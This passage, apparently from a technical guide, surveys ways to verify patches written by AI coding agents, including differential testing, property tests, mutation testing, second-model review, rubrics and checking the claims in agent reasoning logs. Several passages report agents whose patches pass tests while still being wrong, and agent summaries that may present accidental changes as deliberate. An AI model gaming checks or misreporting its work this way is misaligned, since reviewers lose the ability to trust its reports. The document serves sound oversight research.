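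In their study of the 877 patches, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to do this. It finds functions that existing tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both patches and the relevant code and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on each version and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

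PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 215 of these passed all the existing tests. But another 23 patches failed existing tests even though PatchDiff found no difference, so neither check replaces the other.

One of the defects was in the mathematics library sympy, which rejects points with imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, it wrongly rejected ordinary points too. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the reported problem but also allowed imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that creates a point with imaginary coordinates.

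But a difference in behaviour doesn't always mean the patch is wrong. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Two of the correct patches were flagged because the test used inputs for which the program's behaviour is undefined. The other two differed only because the developers' fix included changes unrelated to the issue. In the uncertain cases, the issue didn't specify the behaviour that differed. For example, a patch to the plotting library matplotlib made it possible to save a figure to disk, but the reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' fix kept the canvas available, and the issue didn't require either result.

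From this sample, the researchers estimated that about 11% of all the plausible patches were incorrect. That figure describes agents that have since been replaced, but the method works on any two versions of a program. The sample also suggests checking first for extra changes, because in 21 of the 77 patches the difference came from something extra the agent had changed, and in only 4 from something it had left out.

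### When there is no reference fix

A team working on a live issue has no correct version to compare with, but it can use the base commit to check behaviour that the task shouldn't change. The team first writes down what the request is meant to change, then runs the same inputs on the base commit and the patched code. Any difference outside the intended change is a possible regression. This check would have caught the sympy defect, because the old code already rejected imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 incorrect patches in the PatchDiff sample broke existing behaviour.

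The comparison can't reveal a change that should have happened but didn't. Anyone could create the tag `locked` by typing LOCKED before the NodeBB patch, and they still can after it, so the two versions agree. Wu and colleagues describe a similar limit in UnsatGuided, an older repair tool that added generated tests to guide its repairs. Tests that copy their expected results from a buggy program can preserve the bug. Regressions decreased in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two.

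Someone or something also has to decide which differences are intended. *Testora* (2025) uses a model to generate tests aimed at the change and runs them on both versions. A model then judges whether the purpose stated in the pull request's title, description and commit messages explains each difference. In one case, a pull request was supposed to add support for a different array format to functions that estimate entropy, but it also changed the numbers they returned, and the developers had merged it without noticing. ORION, the tool in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026), first works out which behaviour the change may affect, then generates tests. It uses fixed rules and a model's judgment to separate intended changes from regressions.

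When an agent wrote the patch, the intention should come from the user's request rather than the agent's description, which might present an accidental change as deliberate.

Comparing outputs and stored data is usually better than comparing how the program runs internally. PATCH-SIM, another older tool that Wu and colleagues discuss, assumes that a good patch hardly changes the internal behavior of runs that already succeeded. It rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers, because valid patches sometimes change that behavior more than the tool assumes. Across ten repair tools, filtering patches with PATCH-SIM reduced the number of correct first suggestions from 176 to 127.

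### Property-based testing and fuzzing

A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Its author writes the rule, called a *property*, and a *generator* that produces valid inputs. A testing tool then searches for an input that breaks the rule. QuickCheck introduced the approach for the programming language Haskell in 2000, and Hypothesis is a widely used tool for Python.

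A property that catches the NodeBB defect could read:

```
For every reserved tag t,
and every text s made from t by changing the case of its letters
or adding spaces before or after it:

    when an ordinary user posts a new topic with the tag s,
    the tags stored for that topic include no reserved tag.
```

The test fails as soon as the generator produces `LOCKED`. Because the rule concerns the stored tags, whoever writes it doesn't have to know how NodeBB cleans them. But the generator needs to vary the case and spacing of reserved tags, because random text would almost never spell one, and producing only `locked` would let the faulty patch pass. A patch that rejected every tag would also satisfy the rule, so a second property should require that ordinary tags still work. Extending the test to edited topics could cause a false alarm, because an ordinary user may correct a typo in a topic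 that a moderator has already tagged `locked`.

*Fuzzing* also generates large numbers of inputs, often malformed ones, but usually checks only that the program doesn't crash or misuse memory. It would miss the NodeBB defect, because nothing crashes, but it can catch other defects. Wu and colleagues report that Opad, which checks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches without being given the correct output. These checks can also make a valid patch look faulty. In one case, a valid patch triggered an older, unrelated defect.

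Models can write property-based tests that find real bugs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran two model-based test writers on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and fixed 23. The rest are unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong. The better test writer covered less of the code in the compilers and the database PostgreSQL than fuzzers built for those kinds of program, but more in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

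*PBT-Bench* (2026) contains 100 problems with known answers, drawn from 40 Python libraries. The problems use planted bugs that break documented rules and that the libraries' own tests miss. The best agent found 83% of the bugs. Sixteen combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%, so a team checking an important component may gain more from adding a second model than from rerunning the first.

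### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as `<` changed to `<=`, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is *killed* if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Once someone has corrected the NodeBB patch, a useful mutant would remove the conversion to lower case before the comparison, because if that mutant survives, no test checks for the bypass.

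*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults (mutants) in code that agents had patched in SWE-bench Verified. The existing tests in the files the agents edited caught 45.6% of them, while the agents' own tests caught 68.1%. The agents' tests were therefore more sensitive to changes in the new code, but they still missed almost a third of the faults.

A high mutation score doesn't show that the code is right, because mutation testing treats the current behaviour as correct. Tests for exact matching, for example, could kill every mutant of the faulty NodeBB comparison. Coverage has a similar weakness. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models generated tests from buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with whether the tests detected the bug.

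The typical false alarm is an *equivalent mutant*, a change that makes no difference to what the program does. No test can detect it, so trying to write one wastes time. More realistic faults also give more useful results. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) instructs its fault-planting agents to break one rule of the specification at a time, through a mistake that a programmer could plausibly make. The agents may not write code that recognises a test and fails on purpose. Since the tests have to run again for each mutant, teams can save time by planting faults only in the lines that a patch changed.

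### Formal proof

All the checks so far try a limited number of inputs, while a formal proof covers every input that a specification allows. Someone writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a tool checks a proof that the code satisfies it. If the tool finds no proof, the code may be wrong, or it may be correct but lack a stated condition that the proof needs.

Few repositories have such a specification, and writing one takes skilled work. The work is worthwhile mainly for small, critical parts, such as a permission check. The specification can also contain the same mistake as the code. If its author wrote that a tag is reserved only when it exactly matches an entry in the list, the faulty NodeBB comparison would satisfy the specification, and the proof would succeed.

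If a function has a written contract stating what it requires and guarantees, a less demanding option is to search automatically for inputs that violate it. Wu and colleagues describe a study that used a tool called Pex to do this for patches to small programs. Each violation gives the reviewer a concrete input to try. A search that finds none doesn't rule out violations, because it covers only some of the possible inputs.

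### What to record with a verdict

The table sets out the five-part record that Wu and colleagues propose, with invented entries for the NodeBB property in the right-hand column.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test origin and exposure | Who wrote the test, from what material, and whether the agent saw it or its results | A second model wrote it from the request and the base commit. The agent saw neither the test nor its results. |
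| Behaviours covered | Which inputs and functions the test exercised | New topics by ordinary users, with changes of case and added spaces. Edits to existing topics are not covered. |
| Oracle | Where the expected result came from, and what it shares with the patch | The request, which reserves the tags for privileged users. Both models come from the same company. |
| Execution integrity | Versions, skipped tests, timeouts and repeated runs | 500 inputs on the patched code, none skipped. The failure occurred in all five repeat runs. |
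| Adjudication | The input that decided the matter, who judged it, and any disagreement | Typing LOCKED created `locked`. A maintainer confirmed that this violates the request. |

The first and third items are separate because a test can be independent in one respect and not in another. A test may be new to an agent even though the same model wrote it in another session. The model may also have seen a project's hidden tests during training. A single label such as "independently tested" would hide both problems.

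The last item needs "uncertain" as an option, along with "correct" and "incorrect". When the request doesn't specify the behaviour in question, more test runs can't settle the answer, but in live work the team can ask the person who made the request.

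## Review of the change by a second model

A second model can also review a patch by reading it, usually without running the program. It can judge matters that no test covers, such as whether the patch changes more than it needs to or ignores the project's conventions. It judges the patch against its own reading of the request and the code, which can be as mistaken as the coding agent's.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

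At a minimum, the reviewer receives the *diff*, the lines that the patch adds and removes. Many setups also provide the request, access to the repository or the test output. In the flipt case, the diff alone doesn't show that a call is missing, but a reviewer that can search the repository can open the configuration loader and see that the loader never calls the new method.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built the code reviewer for Codex. A GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), however, eight models given only the diffs of 350 pull requests detected 15–31% of the issues that people had flagged, and all eight did worse when Kumar added file contents and further context. The results may differ because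 Kumar fixed the context in advance, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could look up what it needed. This is a guess, since the studies also differ in their models and scoring.

For each defect, a useful review gives the location, an input or sequence of calls that triggers it, and the code that supports the finding. A developer can then confirm the finding without repeating the review, and can turn the failing input into a test. The review also lists what the reviewer couldn't check.

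| Design | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reviewer | Looks for problems under a general instruction | Comments on particular lines |
| Structured reasoning | Fills in a template of premises and execution traces before concluding | A verdict with its argument |
| Rubric for the task | One model writes criteria and another marks the patch against them | A score and a list of failed criteria |
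| Trained scoring model | Learns from patches labelled correct or incorrect | A probability that the patch is correct |

### Free-form reviewers and the cost of false alarms

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 584 pull requests, each with a known defect. The strongest agents found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The defects come from issues that users later reported, so the people who reviewed the original changes presumably missed them. Finding a third of those would be useful if the reviewer didn't also raise too many false alarms.

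A fair human baseline is missing. Kumar describes the models as far below human experts, but the models had to find issues that people had flagged, so people would score 100% by definition. METR's study of maintainers showed that human verdicts are also noisy.

OpenAI tracks how often a reviewer's comment leads the author to change the code. Its reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. This rate only roughly measures precision, because authors sometimes ignore correct comments or make harmless changes to satisfy wrong ones.

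Precision depends heavily on the share of patches that are defective. Suppose that 5% of patches are defective, and that a reviewer flags 80% of the defective patches and 10% of the correct ones. Among 100 patches, it flags on average 4 of the 5 defective ones and 9.5 of the 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of the patches it flags are defective. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions.

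| Defective patches | Recall | False alarm rate | True alarms per 100 patches | False alarms per 100 patches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 5% | 33% | 10% | 1.7 | 9.5 | 15% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3 | 1.9 | 61% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 16 | 8 | 67% |

A developer who finds that seven comments in ten are wrong will probably stop reading them, and the reviewer's 80% recall then does no good. *CR-Bench* (2026), the benchmark's first version, reports that engineers who used live review agents said noisy comments slowed them down and discouraged adoption. In the third row, losing one true alarm avoids more than seven false ones.

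Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as the expected value of showing a comment:

```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking the comment
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. At 30% precision, each comment saves the team a net average of one minute. At 61%, it saves about 23. This calculation counts only the comments that developers see, so a reviewer that almost never comments can still score well. A team therefore also needs to measure recall, for example on old pull requests with known defects.

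### Reasoning that must show its steps

Two patches for Django changed how it prints the last two digits of years before 1000. One of them called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. A model that reasoned freely assumed `format` was Python's built-in function and concluded that the patches did the same thing. But the module defines its own `format`, which expects a date rather than a number, so the call crashes.

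*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) uses this example to show the value of a fixed template. Before concluding that two patches are equivalent, meaning that they get the same test results, the model must state what each patch changes, trace each test through the code with each patch, and predict whether the test passes. In the Django case, filling in the trace led the model to look up the definition of `format`.

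On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches from SWE-bench Verified, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and its average number of steps from 10 to 28. The model could read the repository and the tests but not run them. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The reported percentages imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. With the template, the model wrongly reported a difference in 7 equivalent pairs, down from 22, but it still missed 12 of the 70 real differences, down from 15.

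In a second experiment, the model compared each of 200 agent-written patches, half of them correct, with the developers' own fix. The template raised accuracy from 87% to 93%. This experiment is the closest to ordinary patch review, but its results overstate what a team can expect, because nobody has the developers' fix when reviewing new work. The remaining errors included incomplete traces and guesses about outside libraries based on function names. Sometimes the model noticed a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant.

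A detailed argument can also make a wrong answer more convincing. On one question about existing code, the model carefully traced five functions but missed that later code already handled the problem it reported. Some researchers therefore want a program to check the argument. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes how to translate an agent's reasoning steps into formal statements. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), the model gathers evidence, but a fixed rule determines whether that evidence is enough for a verdict.

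### Rubrics and trained scoring models

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to judge whether a patch is correct using a rubric, which is a list of smaller criteria. An agent first explores the repository and writes criteria about the scope of the edits, the requirement, the integrity of the code and tests, and behaviour at run time. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A second model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the patch's score is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

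Reading the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one task, a model that saw only the issue wrote that the patch should target "code paths handling relational operators", while an agent that had read the code named the method to add and the class it belonged in.

The researchers used the rubrics to choose among 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, all written by the small open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Choosing at random solved 39.6% of the tasks, and choosing a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%. Choosing with the rubrics solved 54.2%, compared with 50.2% when GPT-5 judged the patches directly and 49.0% with tests written by an agent. In a separate set of patches from another small model, the patch that passed the official tests scored higher on the rubrics than the patch that failed them in about 89% of pairs. The rubrics cost about $0.29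 per task, compared with $0.52 for the generated tests.

Ranking patches is easier than deciding whether to accept one. An invented rubric for the faulty NodeBB patch shows the difficulty:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans a tag as NodeBB does before comparing it with the reserved tags | 3 | No |
| Lets privileged users add reserved tags | 3 | Yes |
| Leaves ordinary tags working | 2 | Yes |
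| Edits only code that handles tags | 2 | Yes |

The patch scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Raghavendra and colleagues count a score of 0.7 as acceptance in their analysis, so the patch would pass even though any user can bypass the restriction. A team that uses rubrics to accept patches should reject any patch that fails an essential criterion, whatever its total score.

Rubrics can also find defects that tests miss. For example, saving a matplotlib figure with a small plot inside a larger one crashed because the code received no renderer, the object that draws the figure. One patch returned an empty bounding box when the renderer was missing. It passed every official test but scored low on the rubric. Among patches that passed the tests but scored low, 54% of the failed criteria pointed to something useful, such as a missed root cause. The other 46% were mostly redundant, too prescriptive or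 in conflict with the specification or the tests. GPT-5, not people, made these judgments, so the split is uncertain.

A trained scoring model learns from examples instead of following written criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,696 patches with known test results to say whether a patch is correct, and used its probability of answering yes as the score. They also trained the same model to write rubrics, and selecting patches with those rubrics worked better than selecting them by score. But the rubric method also relied on a stronger model, GPT-5, to grade the patches. A scoring model trained on test results can learn the tests' mistakes, and a developer can't see from its score what to fix.

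OpenAI trains its reviewer to write comments that people can use. Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the automated checks used to train code-writing models. Those checks are allowed to be oversensitive because no developer has to read their false alarms.

### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a small, controlled study and the soundest recent test of self-review. In it, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and returned a final program. Hidden tests decided whether that program was correct.

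| Author | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5 but gave Claude Opus 4.7 no net gain. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke more of them than it repaired. The reviewer's skill relative to the author's seems to matter more than whether the two models differ. The breakages also suggest that a reviewer should report defects rather than rewrite the code, or that the tests should run again after a rewrite. These results come from contest problems, which fit in one file, so they may not carry over to large repositories.

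The model didn't do these self-reviews in the conversation where it had written the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026) found across four datasets that models more often overlooked incorrect or risky actions when judging them right after producing them than when judging the same actions in a new conversation. Telling a model that it was the author didn't by itself cause the effect. Starting the review in a new session is therefore an easy precaution. Kleene, a review system at the company GA technologies, starts its reviewers without the earlier conversation (*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, 2026).

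A model that reviews its own work in a new session still has the blind spots that come from its training. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 Korean texts, ten of them code, with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the texts, in a new session, and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the model that wrote the texts found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Song also couldn't check the records of the same-model reviews against their raw output. The result is a reason to try a second model, but it is weak evidence of how much one adds.

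In Codex, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues check for shared blind spots by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in Codex's code and in human code. They consider the current rates, 46% for Codex's code and 53% for human code, similar enough to suggest that the reviewer remains effective. The comparison can't detect a defect that both author and reviewer miss, because the reviewer doesn't comment on it.

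### Persuasive explanations, missing code and the wrong question

A reviewer may judge the agent's explanation instead of its code. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that models changed their verdicts on identical code when the prompt contained cues such as a claim of authority or extra text. Some shifts were large enough to change which model ranked higher. A team can measure this bias by having the reviewer judge the same patch with and without the agent's summary, and by swapping the order of the patches when the reviewer compares two.

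Another remedy is to withhold the agent's explanation from the reviewing model. Raghavendra and colleagues gave the model that graded patches the problem, the rubric and the final patch, but not the agent's reasoning. RETRACE, the method in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), withholds the patch at first, so that the finished code can't influence the judgment of what the repair should do. It works that out from the issue and the repository, then checks whether the patch does it.

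A reviewer can make a different kind of error when it can't see code that the patch depends on, such as a library or a service in another repository. It may guess how that code behaves from a function's name. Giving it the exact library version and the related repositories reduces the guessing. The reviewer should report any code it still can't open as unchecked. In early 2026, Anthropic examined the effect of missing context by re-running its reviewer on a bug that review had missed.

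The question a reviewer is asked also affects what it finds. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes an informal test in which five models caught serious production failures in their own code 13% of the time when simply asked to review it. They explained the failures every time when the question named the situation. For example, they approved code that retries failed requests but recognised its danger when asked what happens if 1,000 clients use it at once. Such a question gives away much of the answer, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how well the models find unknown defects.

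*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code. Instead of giving the reviewer longer instructions for every change, a team could keep a few questions for particular kinds of change, such as a question about simultaneous failures for changes to retry code. Before adopting a question, the team should also test it on correct patches to see how many false alarms it adds.

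### Project conventions as review criteria

Some of the best questions for a reviewing model come from the project's own conventions. The template library Jinja requires a changelog entry with every code change, but an agent's patch passed all 171 functional checks without one. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, which collects such conventions before work on a task begins. RepoNorm records each *norm* as a rule, along with the files it covers, when it applies and any exceptions.

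RepoNorm takes explicit norms from contribution guides and configuration files, and infers others from the code. In Jinja, several functions that reduce a list to a single value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. That suggests a rule for all such functions, but `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrows the rule to functions that pick an element from the list, such as `first` and `max`, and checks it again. It accepts a norm only if the current code or documents support it and no important conflict remains. Older commits can help explain a norm but aren't enough to establish it. Unresolved cases go to a separate list for review.

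GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted norms correct in every detail. Two people checked a smaller sample of norms from before and after a further review step. Where they agreed with each other, they also agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The accepted norms fully covered only 22% of the 160 norms the researchers had collected for their test tasks. After an automated reviewer admitted more candidates from the unresolved list, coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to 75%.

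He and colleagues gave the accepted norms to coding agents rather than to reviewers. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, compliance with norms on matters such as tests, documentation and changelogs rose from 34% to 49%. Two other models also improved, but the gains in functional correctness weren't statistically significant. The experiment covered six fairly small Python projects.

Using norms as review criteria is a plausible next step, and Kleene already does something similar with a team's written rules. One of its reviewers reads a short description of when each rule applies, then opens only the rules that seem relevant to the change, so that a long list of conventions doesn't distract it from the patch.

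A wrong norm does more damage than a single wrong comment, because it can cause the same false alarm on every patch it covers. Each comment based on a norm should link to the supporting document or code, so that a developer can correct the norm itself. Norms also go out of date, so RepoNorm's collection needs rechecking when the files it is based on change.

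## Checking the agent's claims about the codebase

While working on Navidrome, an open-source music server, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that a check called `isWritable` protected every update to a playlist. The check protects only changes to the list of tracks, so the agent's patch still let other users overwrite a public playlist's metadata. A reviewer who reads only the patch has to guess at this assumption, but one who also reads the agent's log can find it there and compare it with the code.

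The Navidrome, flipt and NodeBB examples come from the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. They ran four open-weight models on the same 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks with the same agent software, and kept the full chain of thought. Of the 400 trajectories, 212 ended in a patch that passed the tests and 188 in one that failed. The procedure below follows theirs but adds a step for finding out what the agent had seen.

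### Extracting and sorting the claims

A language model goes through the agent's reasoning one step at a time and lists the claims. For each claim, it writes a statement that makes sense on its own, quotes the words that support it, names the subject and lists any files mentioned. The statement must keep the original conditions, because "this returns null when the table is empty" may be true even if "this returns null" is false. A program then checks that the quotation appears word for word in the log, which guards against claims the model made up.

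Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna for this. They gave it the task and the latest tool results so it could work out what phrases like "this function" referred to. They withheld the correct patch and the test results, because a model given the outcome of a run may report mistakes the agent didn't make.

The subject of a claim determines how to check it:

| Subject | Example | How to check it | Share of claims |
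|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | `isWritable` protects every playlist update | Trace the behaviour through the code, or run it | 43.9% |
| Gap | The `run` method discards a result that it should return | Compare the code with the requirement | 2.3% |
| Requirement | The parser must raise an error when it gets no command | Look for an input where the claim and the task description disagree | 31.9% |
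| Fix | Searching the patterns in reverse order gives the newest one priority | Look for a counterexample | 22.0% |

Two of the researchers checked 2,149 extracted claims and found 93.3% of them correct. Another 3.8% had the wrong subject, and 2.9% weren't checkable claims about the task. The researchers didn't measure how many claims the model missed.

### Checking each claim at the base commit

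A second model then assesses the claims in a fresh copy of the repository at the base commit, without the agent's edits. The assessing model can search the repository, run code and fetch official library documentation. It has to cite the exact lines behind each judgment and return one of three verdicts:

- *supported*, if the evidence confirms the claim
- *refuted*, if the evidence contradicts it
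- *unresolved*, if the evidence does neither

In one task for the automation tool Ansible, an agent had to manage rules in iptables, the Linux firewall program. The agent claimed that whenever iptables failed to find a rule, the code had to check whether the rule's chain (a named list of rules) existed. The assessing model refuted this with two pieces of evidence. The iptables manual lists several built-in chains, which always exist, and a test in an isolated system showed that the extra check was unnecessary for one of them.

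The researchers checked 896 refuted claims by hand and agreed with 86.3% of the refutations. Because about one in seven refutations was wrong, each one needs its evidence attached when it goes to a developer or back to the agent.

### Finding out what the agent had seen

The assessing model doesn't see the agent's tool results, so it can judge whether a claim is true but not whether the agent had grounds for it. That takes a separate search of the log:

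1. Find the step where the claim first appears, using the quotation.
2. List the file contents, search results and command output that the agent had received by then, with line numbers.
3. Check whether these include the lines that the assessing model cited, or anything else that would settle the claim.
4. Record whether the agent had seen enough to support the claim, only part of what it needed, nothing relevant, or evidence against it.

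Wang and colleagues didn't do this, so nobody knows how many of their supported claims were lucky guesses. The closest evidence is in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents and identified the error that decided the outcome of each. The most common error, in 30.7% of the runs, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people reviewed each one. The seven models in the study are now old, so the percentage may have changed.

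In one of these runs, an agent tried to move into a project's folder before building a website. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output as a sign of success. It built the site in the wrong folder and got its first error message 21 steps later. A search of the log at step 2 would have found no evidence for the claim "I am in the repository". Across all the failed runs, the deciding error came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared at around step 16. Checking an agent's early assumptions could therefore prevent a lot of wasted work.

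It can be hard to say how much code an agent must read before a claim counts as grounded. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, illustrate the problem with a short C function much like this one:

```
int first_value(struct Record *rec) {
    int *values = rec->data;
    memset(rec, 0, sizeof(*rec));
    return values[0];
}
```

`memset` fills the structure `rec` with zeros. If `data` is an array stored inside the structure, `values` points into the zeroed memory and the function returns zero. If `data` is a pointer to memory somewhere else, that memory keeps its old contents and the function can return any number. An agent that has read every line of the function but hasn't seen the definition of `Record` is guessing if it claims that `first_value` always returns zero.

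When some of the code is unavailable, an auditor can ask what it would have to look like for the claim to be true. Liu and colleagues test claims this way by having a model write the missing parts and then running the completed program. They discuss an AI-generated security report submitted to cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. The report claimed that copying a string could overflow a buffer, but the code checks the string's length just before copying it. The overflow could happen only if another cURL function returned a string without an end marker and reported the wrong length. Few developers would accept that assumption, and the real function does neither.

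### How often the claims were wrong

Wang and colleagues extracted 76,537 claims, or about 191 per trajectory. The assessing model marked 81.8% of them as supported, 11.2% as refuted and 7.1% as unresolved. After allowing for the model's wrong refutations, the researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were faulty. This is a minimum because they didn't search the other claims for errors the model had missed. They later identified 182 key faulty claims by hand, and the model had marked 150 of these (82.4%) as refuted. If it caught other faulty claims at the same rate, the true share would be nearer 12%.

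The assessing model refuted 13.5% of the claims about existing code and 14.7% of those about fixes, but only 5.5% of those about requirements. An agent can usually read a requirement directly from the task description, whereas it has to infer how the code behaves from the parts it has opened. Claims about fixes are even harder to get right, because the agent has to predict what code will do before anyone has written it. SWE-bench Pro also describes the required behaviour in detail, so agents probably misread requirements more often when a colleague writes a one-line request.

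These differences can make comparisons between models misleading. Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 of the 100 tasks, compared with 44 for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, yet 12.0% of its claims were refuted, compared with 9.8% for the older model. The newer model made about 106 more claims per trajectory, and 81 of those were about existing code, where mistakes are common. The number of claims about requirements hardly changed.

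Suppose a model is wrong in 14% of its claims about code and 5% of its claims about requirements. If it makes equal numbers of both, its overall error rate is 9.5%. If three-quarters of its claims are about code, the overall rate is about 11.8%, although the model is just as reliable on each subject. Wang and colleagues did the same calculation for the Qwen models. With Qwen3.6's error rate on each subject and Qwen3.8's mix of claims, the overall rate would be 11.7%, so the change in mix accounts for 1.9 of the 2.2 percentage points by which the rate rose from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8. Teams should therefore compare models or versions separately for each subject.

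Raw counts of faulty claims can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 60% more faulty claims than DeepSeek-V3.2 because it made more than twice as many claims overall, even though its error rate was lower (10.1% compared with 13.3%).

### Why looking up names is not enough

People often picture a language model's mistakes as inventions, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Such errors are easy to find with a compiler or a text search. But among the 773 faulty claims that the researchers confirmed by hand, they were a small minority:

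| What is wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It misstates what a real object does | 53.3% | JavaScript's `at()` gives 0 when the index is not a number. (It gives the first element.) |
| It is too general | 24.7% | All of a browser's special fixes for websites use generated names. (The one for Google Docs doesn't.) |
| It names a wrong or missing object | 11.3% | A Redis library has a setting called `MaxConnIdleTime`. (The name is `ConnMaxIdleTime`.) |
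| It leaves something out | 10.7% | The code uses a database library only for locking. (It also uses it to set the version.) |

To refute the agent's claim in the Navidrome case, someone has to follow the code that updates a playlist's metadata or try to change another user's playlist. A search for `isWritable` would seem to confirm the claim, because `isWritable` exists and does guard playlists.

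Names of packages outside the repository still need checking, because an attacker can register a name that a model invented and wait for someone to install the package. This is called *slopsquatting*. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models answered without tools, so agents that can search a registry may invent fewer names.

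A lookup therefore has to check more than whether a package exists. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) follow the existence check with a classifier that examines the name and the package's registry data for signs of risk. Their tool also handles Python packages whose install and import names differ. For example, `import cv2` loads the package installed as `opencv-python`. Churilov's earlier results counted such correct imports as invented packages. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

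### Finding the claims that matter

A faulty claim is weak evidence that the patch is wrong. Of the 212 successful trajectories in the study by Wang and colleagues, 205 (96.7%) contained at least one faulty claim, and the two with the most, 128 each, both solved their tasks. Failed trajectories averaged more faulty claims (25.2 compared with 17.9), mainly because they contained more claims of every kind. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others didn't, the error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher in the failed attempts, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

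Some faulty claims do no harm because the agent corrects itself. In one trajectory, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then ran a check and found that it didn't. Other faulty claims do no harm because the patch doesn't depend on them. For example, the agent wrongly claimed that all the browser's special fixes use generated names, but it gave its own new fix a generated name, so the patch handled that fix correctly.

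In the failed trajectories, the assessing model refuted 4,741 claims and the researchers found 182 key faulty claims, or about one for every 26 refutations. If one in seven refutations is wrong, a typical failed trajectory contains three or four mistaken refutations and one key faulty claim. A developer who received the whole list of refutations would probably stop reading before reaching the key faulty claim.

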